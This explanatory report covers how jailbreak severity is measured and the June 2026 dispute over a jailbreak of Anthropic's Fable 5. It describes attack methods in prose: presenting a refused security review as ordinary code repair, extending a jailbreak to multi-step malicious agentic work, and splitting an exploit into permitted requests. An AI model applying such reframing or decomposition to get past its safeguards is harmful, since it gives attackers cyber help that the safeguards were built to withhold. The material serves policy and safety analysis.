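If two raters each call 90% of answers safe, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

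| Study | What people had to decide | Agreement among people | Performance of the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Does the answer give specific, usable help with the request? | 0.80 | Agreed with people on 89.0% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Did the jailbreak succeed? | 0.84 | Kappa of 0.80 for the two best judges |
| Huang and colleagues | Is the answer complete and on the subject? | 0.86 | Agreed with people on 97.27% of answers |
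| Maple and colleagues | Does the answer break the safety standard? | 0.88 | Missed 16.4% of unsafe answers; flagged 37.9% of safe ones |

The first three figures for agreement among people are kappas. Maple and colleagues don't name the statistic behind their 0.88, so it may not be comparable to the other three.

People agree well on these yes-or-no questions, but the scores depend on how many easy cases the sample contains. Llama Guard was one of the two best judges in Security Cube, but the judge based on it found none of the 73 successful jailbreaks in the JailMeter test. The tests were set up differently, but part of the reason may be that Huang and colleagues had removed plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right, from the JailMeter sample.

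### How many tasks it covers

Researchers can measure breadth directly by trying a jailbreak on many requests, but the result depends on which requests they choose. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. The experts disagreed more about the chemistry and explosives requests, because legitimate industry uses many of the same materials and methods.

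The team tested jailbreaks in stages to limit costs. A jailbreak had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a field, then at least half of another 24, and finally at least 75% of all 72. A jailbreak that passed all three stages had worked on at least 54 requests in a single field, which is much better evidence of breadth than answers to the five or ten questions in OpenAI's earlier bounties.

Errors by the judge also affect which jailbreaks count as universal. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because some attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, did pass in biology. But the judge missed only 11% of successful jailbreaks in cyber, so the team's failure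 to find a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than a similar result in cyber would be.

Security Cube measures breadth across models instead of tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate each model's share of an attack's total success, square the shares and add them up. Dividing 1 by the result gives roughly the number of models on which the attack works. The attack that succeeded almost every time on six models and rarely on the other four scores 0.16, or about six models. The broadest attacks score 0.11, or about nine. But the score ignores the overall success rate, so an attack that worked 5% of the time on every model would score the same as one that worked 95% of the time.

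### How much effort it takes

Attacks with similar success rates can take very different amounts of effort. Two attacks in Security Cube had average success rates of 55% and 58%, but Xu and colleagues found that, on one small model, the first used about 900 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and the second about 444,000.

The FAR.AI leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues started from 67 techniques, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer.

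| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This makes finding jailbreaks look cheap if many of them are minor variants of the same idea. The team therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one, by multiplying the price of each attempt, the number of combinations the attacker would have to try, and the number of attempts needed to test each combination. This estimate corrects for near-duplicates.

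The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, put the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field at $24. In the technical report, Timm and colleagues estimated $206 for an attacker who first tries each combination on eight requests and drops the weak ones, and $954 for one who tests every combination in full. The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest. The ranking of models is much more reliable, since Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under all the assumptions the team tried. A separate leaderboard from a security company, described in F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), also ranked Fable 5 the most secure and Grok 4.5 the least.

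The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and the team calculated the minimum cost of a search from that. Testing ten times as many combinations without success would raise the bound roughly tenfold, although the model would be no safer. The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

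The dollar figures are a good measure of how well a model resists cheap, automated attacks that use known techniques. They cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time, the cost of building the toolkit, or the risk that the developer will notice the attempts and close the account. They also leave out skill, which made a large difference. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it without having to search for one.

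A low cost also doesn't make a jailbreak severe. A $58 jailbreak of a model with modest abilities may be less dangerous than a $50,000 jailbreak of a much more capable one. The leaderboard measures the strength of the safeguards, so an assessor would still need to find out what the model can do once they fail.

### How much it adds

None of these four studies measures capability gain. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Their labellers, who were experts in red-teaming rather than chemistry or biology, checked that an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess.

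Earlier research found that jailbreaking could make a model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. The resulting wrong answers might once have offered some protection, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that the effect disappears as models become more capable. Developers therefore can't count on it.

To measure the gain properly, researchers would need to have people or AI agents attempt the same task twice, once with the jailbroken model and once with the best tools already available. Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with other models was a rough version of this. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers can't safely carry out a weapons task to the end. With a moving baseline like the one in CJS, they would also have to repeat the experiment whenever a better public model appeared.

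The enablement scale used by Maple and colleagues is the closest substitute for a measure of severity in these studies. An answer scores 1 if it contains only background or widely available information, and 2 if it gives specific help that materially increases someone's ability to do harm. Nine people independently rated 40 answers. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe but only 0.63 on enablement. Raters can disagree about the exact score and still reach the same verdict, because any answer that scores 0 or 1 on both scales counts as safe. The sample is small, but it suggests that people find it much harder to agree on how much an answer helps than on whether it is safe.

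That should concern anyone using CJS, which requires finer distinctions. Assessors must choose among more levels of capability gain, score three other axes, and rate a whole jailbreak instead of a single answer. The agreement figures in these studies come from judgements of individual answers, so they don't measure how often two assessors would give a jailbreak the same CJS level. Disagreement would matter most at the bottom of the scale. If one assessor thinks a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools and another thinks it adds a little, the first must rate it CJS-0, while the second also counts the other three axes. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore lead to very different ratings for a public jailbreak that is easy to use and works on many tasks. Developers could find out how often this happens by giving the same reports to several assessors and publishing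 all their scores.

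## What did the US government do about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government restricted Fable 5, President Trump issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let officials examine a new AI model up to 30 days before release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted that the order contained no mechanism for stopping a release.

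Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after weeks of testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and others. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had the government's explicit approval, and an administration official's complaint that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both could be true, since Anthropic said at launch that it didn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. But another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected, which is weaker than approval.

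### How the finding reached the White House

Within two days of Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government on Thursday 11 June.

Accounts differ on who started that conversation. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a government request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Nolan could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests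 (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). If it had, officials were looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 before Amazon reported one.

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had all found a way to reach the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, but Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak. Neither outlet named the five companies, and they could have passed on a concern without finding a bypass themselves, so it is unclear whether any company except Amazon had evidence.

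### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials to decide on a response. The White House also asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. A White House official told Politico that they felt they had "proof".

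At about noon, officials asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. Administration officials said they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

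Amodei spoke to about six senior officials over three calls. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline, a little over three days after Fable 5 was released.

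### What the letter required

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls for dual-use items. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even within the United States.

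Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreign customers living in the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone.

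Lutnick apparently intended the order to take the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him back that night after realising that it would effectively do so, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter described its reasoning differently. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both descriptions can be true if he named a type of risk without giving evidence for it, which is how Anthropic described the letter. A jailbreak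 of Fable 5 doesn't by itself explain why vetted partners had to lose Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given them with the cyber safeguards already lifted.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation on military intelligence also lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does this in a private notice known as an "is informed" letter, so it doesn't have to publish a general rule first.

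An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before. Mayer Brown considers the order new in several other ways. The department had previously treated a model's weights or source code, but not the model itself, as something it could control. The Trump administration had decided not to enforce even the January 2025 rule on weights.

The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Fable 5's users send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that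 power.

Finally, the military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but questions whether that worry can justify a worldwide restriction.

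Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But the government's reading had some basis. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the export regulations give the department substantial flexibility and that the department had suggested for years that they covered advanced AI. It was still unsettled how to apply them when the model stays on American servers and only access to it crosses a border.

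### What each side said

Anthropic published its account that evening. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. However, Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, and a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

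Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

David Sacks gave the administration's side in a post on X the next day. Sacks, a former White House AI czar, was by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He said the post was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it was second-hand.

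According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's cyber capabilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and when he refused, it issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks rejected the idea that the jailbreak wasn't serious, arguing that it let people operate a cyberweapon. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

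Anthropic described what the bypass had produced in the demonstration, while Sacks described what people might do if they got past the guardrails. Amazon could have said whose description was closer to its findings, but it declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

### What remains disputed

The two sides also disagree about what happened on the calls. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A person close to Anthropic denied that there was any begging and said officials had only set a 90-minute deadline, without giving details of the threat. Parts of both accounts could be true, because nearly three hours passed between the end of the deadline and the arrival of the letter. An official also told Axios that the administration had spent hours talking to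 the company early on Friday, which is less consistent with the timings if officials first asked for Amodei at noon.

Whether Anthropic refused to act depends on what officials had asked it to do. Even by accounts sympathetic to the company, Amodei didn't agree to take the model down. There is much less evidence that he refused to fix the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both sources were anonymous, and each had a reason to favour one side.

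It is also unclear how thoroughly the government checked the finding before it acted. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed addressing, but the article doesn't say whether it ran them before the order. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so any tests before the order must have been quick. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

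Concerns that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos may also have motivated the order, but this is even harder to confirm. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported the connection, but the outlet could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of the access. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

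### From impasse to approval

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials and Cairncross on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder with the technical knowledge to discuss the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists, also spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times.

By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts considered impossible.

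Two days later the negotiators were working on a more achievable goal, setting common benchmarks to judge future jailbreaks and guide decisions about when the government should step in. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026) described the plans, summarising a Politico report. The benchmarks would cover how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what real-world consequences it had. Anthropic outlined its severity scale, CJS, twelve days after that report.

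Also on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler gave a partial answer in July, when he testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

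Meanwhile, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA decided that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The heads of the various agencies then gradually approved the revised changes.

Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

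He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who would use the models. Officials could check a list of infrastructure operators, but not the users of a public chatbot.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its remaining domestic and international partners.

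### The terms of the settlement

The most immediate change was the new classifier. Amazon's technique still gets past it in under 1% of cases. Anthropic says that in those cases the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This seems inconsistent with the US official's claim that CAISI had found Anthropic's earlier changes inadequate. Testers can consider safeguards strong overall and still want the developer to close a particular gap, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting the favourable part of their opinion.

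Anthropic promised that if a future model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also assign technical staff to help them. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the resulting safeguards, tell them about patterns of misuse, and send them its threat intelligence reports before publication.

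Beyond jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to set up teams for joint research with the government, provide computing power for official tests, and help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Many of these promises extend Anthropic's existing work with the government, which had included testing before release for nearly two years. They also leave the company considerable discretion. Anthropic didn't define a "significant" jailbreak, and although it promised to let officials test a model before release, it didn't promise to delay the release if they objected. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick mentioned a further commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he didn't elaborate, so the published promises may not be the whole agreement.

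The administration lifted the controls but still claimed the power to impose them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

A court might have decided whether BIS had that power. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion.

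## Was the Fable 5 jailbreak minor?

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with flaws that public databases already listed, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it on the website of her company, Luta Security. She wrote that the model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

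A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in code (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

Whether the jailbreak was minor depends partly on how much the model helped in the cases Amazon reported, and partly on how much more it would have helped someone who pushed further. The evidence about the reported cases is fairly good, but there is much less about what else the technique could do.

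### What other models could do

After the order, Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

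This is good evidence that the jailbreak added nothing in the cases Amazon reported. Anyone who wanted to find those flaws could have used a model that stayed on sale after 12 June. According to Anthropic's first statement, other public models also found the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, so the result holds whether or not the baseline includes jailbroken rivals. Anthropic didn't say whether those models could also produce the exploit demonstration without a jailbreak.

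The comparison can't show what else the technique might have made possible. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple, and a test that both weak and strong models pass can't distinguish between them. Publicly listed flaws are an especially weak test because they may have been in a model's training data. The planted flaws avoid that problem, but the public accounts don't describe how hard they were to find.

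A more informative test would use flaws that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 miss. If Fable 5 found them when someone used Amazon's technique, the jailbreak would give attackers a capability those two models lack. Anthropic didn't report such a test. Outsiders would need Amazon's paper to repeat the comparison that Anthropic did report.

Amazon's researchers gave the same prompts to Mythos and Opus, which may help explain why some officials believed that companies had reached Mythos's full cyber abilities. Fable 5 could have matched Mythos exactly on easy code, and an accurate report of that would alarm anyone who didn't know that Haiku 4.5 could match it too. This explanation is a guess, because Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

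### The exploit code

Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few known, minor vulnerabilities. The company added the exploit demonstration to its account on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. The omission was significant because several people familiar with Amazon's concerns had told Axios in mid-June that these centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. It is unclear whether Anthropic already knew about the demonstration on 12 June. It had reviewed a report by then, but could say only that it believed this was the report behind the order.

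Moussouris described patch-testing scripts and didn't mention exploits, but the two may be the same thing. A common way to check a security patch is to run code that triggers the flaw in the old version and confirm that it fails on the new one. An attacker could use that code as a starting point, even though a defender would call it a test.

The demonstration also makes the "minor" label harder to defend under Anthropic's rules. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should refuse for every user. It had earlier said that Amazon's technique reached only routine defensive work that it blocks out of caution. If the demonstration was an exploit in the sense of the July list, the technique unblocked a behaviour that Anthropic meant to block. That would make it closer to a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one.

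Whether the jailbreak was minor depends largely on how close the code came to a working attack. A proof of concept may only make a program crash, while a full exploit lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Security researchers recognise several stages in between, and the later ones often take most of the work. Since Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, it was probably either an early stage or an exploit for a very easy flaw, neither of which would have helped a capable attacker much.

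One could reasonably call the finding "minor" because of what it added, or "narrow harmful" because of the type of output. Anthropic's three classes depend on the type of output, whereas its severity scale, CJS, starts with what a jailbreak adds. Anthropic argued mostly from what the finding added but used a label from the three classes.

### The outside reviewers

Moussouris is the most useful outside witness because she appears to have been the only independent expert to read the paper before the controls became a public dispute. She has ties to both sides. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and has served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board. Her company advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities,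 and she had campaigned against broad export controls on security work long before this case.

She judged the model more favourably than Anthropic did, denying that the behaviour was a bypass at all and calling it "the model working as intended". But Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse some useful security work. Rewording a request got the model to do work it had just refused, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the answer is harmless.

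Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. She was half right, because within weeks Anthropic had a classifier that stopped the technique almost every time, but it also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the cybersecurity startup Corridor, organised the open letter against the controls. After speaking to technical staff involved in the dispute, he told Axios that Amazon's findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. His opinion is informed but seems second-hand, since Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper. The signatories knew from their own work that security teams already used other models to review code. According to Kahn, they named GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as able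 to do similar reviews. Anthropic's tests later supported this claim.

CAISI's opinion would carry more weight because it had access to the safeguards and belongs to the department that imposed the controls. But the public knows about its favourable view of the old and new safeguards only through Anthropic. Anthropic didn't report how severe CAISI thought Amazon's finding was. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's post doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI.

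Officials published much less. CNAS notes that the administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon's credibility is a good reason to believe that its researchers got past the safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that they did, but it doesn't show how dangerous the results were. David Sacks's post and the later testimony to Congress described the risk in general terms, without an example of harmful output.

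### Was there really no universal jailbreak?

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and on 30 June that nobody had found one so far. A UK AISI result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 makes these statements less reassuring.

UK AISI tested the version of the cyber safeguards that Anthropic launched. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work. The jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

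UK AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken didn't measure how Fable 5 compared with other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks.

In the model card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and a task-specific jailbreak as one that unblocks a single task. UK AISI's jailbreak seems to fall between the two, as it worked in more than one area but couldn't reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic's claim was therefore defensible under its own definition. The jailbreak could conceivably have qualified as universal under the definition that Timm and colleagues use, but readers can't check this because the institute's summary gives no success rate.

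This result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement of 30 June that all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor. Questions about exploitation and a series of malicious commands don't sound like requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. The company didn't explain, but it may have been counting only jailbreaks reported after launch, or it may have judged UK AISI's results harmless after reading them.

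In another test described in the model card, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser while the model was running behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those didn't carry over to other tasks, and it found no universal jailbreak. Still, the working Firefox attack is more serious than anything in the public accounts of Amazon's paper.

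Other tests favoured Anthropic. In a public bounty, outsiders spent around 1,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, making about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks. In a private bounty on Fable 5 itself, all 2,000 attempts failed. However, participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and real attackers can do both.

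### The case for treating it as serious

Officials had to consider what the underlying model could do if the jailbreak went further than the demonstration. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, show why that could matter.

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
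| OSS-Fuzz, lowest grade or better | Find a flaw that crashes a program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, second grade or better | Use a flaw to write to the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Firefox 147 | Build a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 is only somewhat better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but in the Firefox test it is ten times as likely to turn one into a working exploit. The test omits some of the browser's normal protections, so the figures overstate how easily either model could attack a real user. Even so, Anthropic's figures contradict the claim in the open letter that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at weaponising exploits. The letter made the same claim about finding flaws, where it is roughly right.

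A jailbreak that only gets the model to find flaws therefore helps an attacker little, while one that also gets it to write full exploits could help a lot. Amazon's result was mostly about finding flaws, but it included one step towards exploitation, so an official could reasonably wonder whether the next step would work too.

UK AISI's experience gives this worry some support. Its testers began with single answers and about two days later were getting several malicious steps in a row. A partial jailbreak can be developed into a better one, and attackers could have kept working on Amazon's technique while officials and Anthropic argued about it. Anthropic had also written in the model card that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Amazon's researchers needed at most two days and a very simple request, although they achieved much less than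 a full breach.

A minor jailbreak is more worrying if such jailbreaks are rare in otherwise sound safeguards. Suppose officials initially thought there was a 5% chance that Fable 5's safeguards had a serious flaw. If testers would find some minor jailbreak in 95% of systems without a serious flaw and 99% of systems with one, finding one would raise that estimate only to 5.2%. But if a jailbreak this simple would turn up within two days in only a quarter of systems without a serious flaw and three quarters of systems with one, finding it that quickly would raise the estimate to about 14%.

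These numbers are invented, but the difference between them affects whether a shutdown is justified. If a shutdown would completely prevent the harm, a 14% probability justifies it when the harm would be at least about seven times as large as the losses from the shutdown. At 5.2%, the harm would have to be at least about 19 times as large. Anthropic had predicted many minor jailbreaks, which supports the lower estimate, but the simplicity of this one supports the higher estimate.

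Anthropic had some evidence that a technique like Amazon's would be hard to extend. It had built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse. The attacker could break a hacking task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might, and rewind the conversation when a classifier blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic published these results three days before the order, so officials could have taken them into account, though they might also have been wary of relying on a company's tests of its own product.

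The government's best argument is therefore that it should be able to act before anyone knows how severe a jailbreak is. This could be correct even if this jailbreak was minor. But the argument justifies restrictions only until someone has run the tests that would determine the severity, and it is much weaker if those tests are quick.

### What later testing adds

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a policy change that lets every user ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code. The model still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need such searches. Anthropic's current rules also allow the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits.

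Anthropic's current rules would permit most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, and might permit all of it if their exploit demonstration was only an input that triggered a flaw. This suggests that Anthropic was sincere when it called the work routine. It doesn't prove that the output was harmless in June, because Anthropic wrote both sets of rules and other models had improved in the meantime.

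The tests of Fable 5.1 also give the best available evidence on whether harmless-looking repair requests can add up to an attack. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw and writing tests to check the fix. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps for turning the material into an exploit.

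This resembles Amazon's method, and the results suggest it doesn't easily give access to the underlying model's full abilities. Anthropic expects less capable models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, but didn't report testing this. The safeguards had also changed since June, so the results are only indirect evidence about the original Fable 5.

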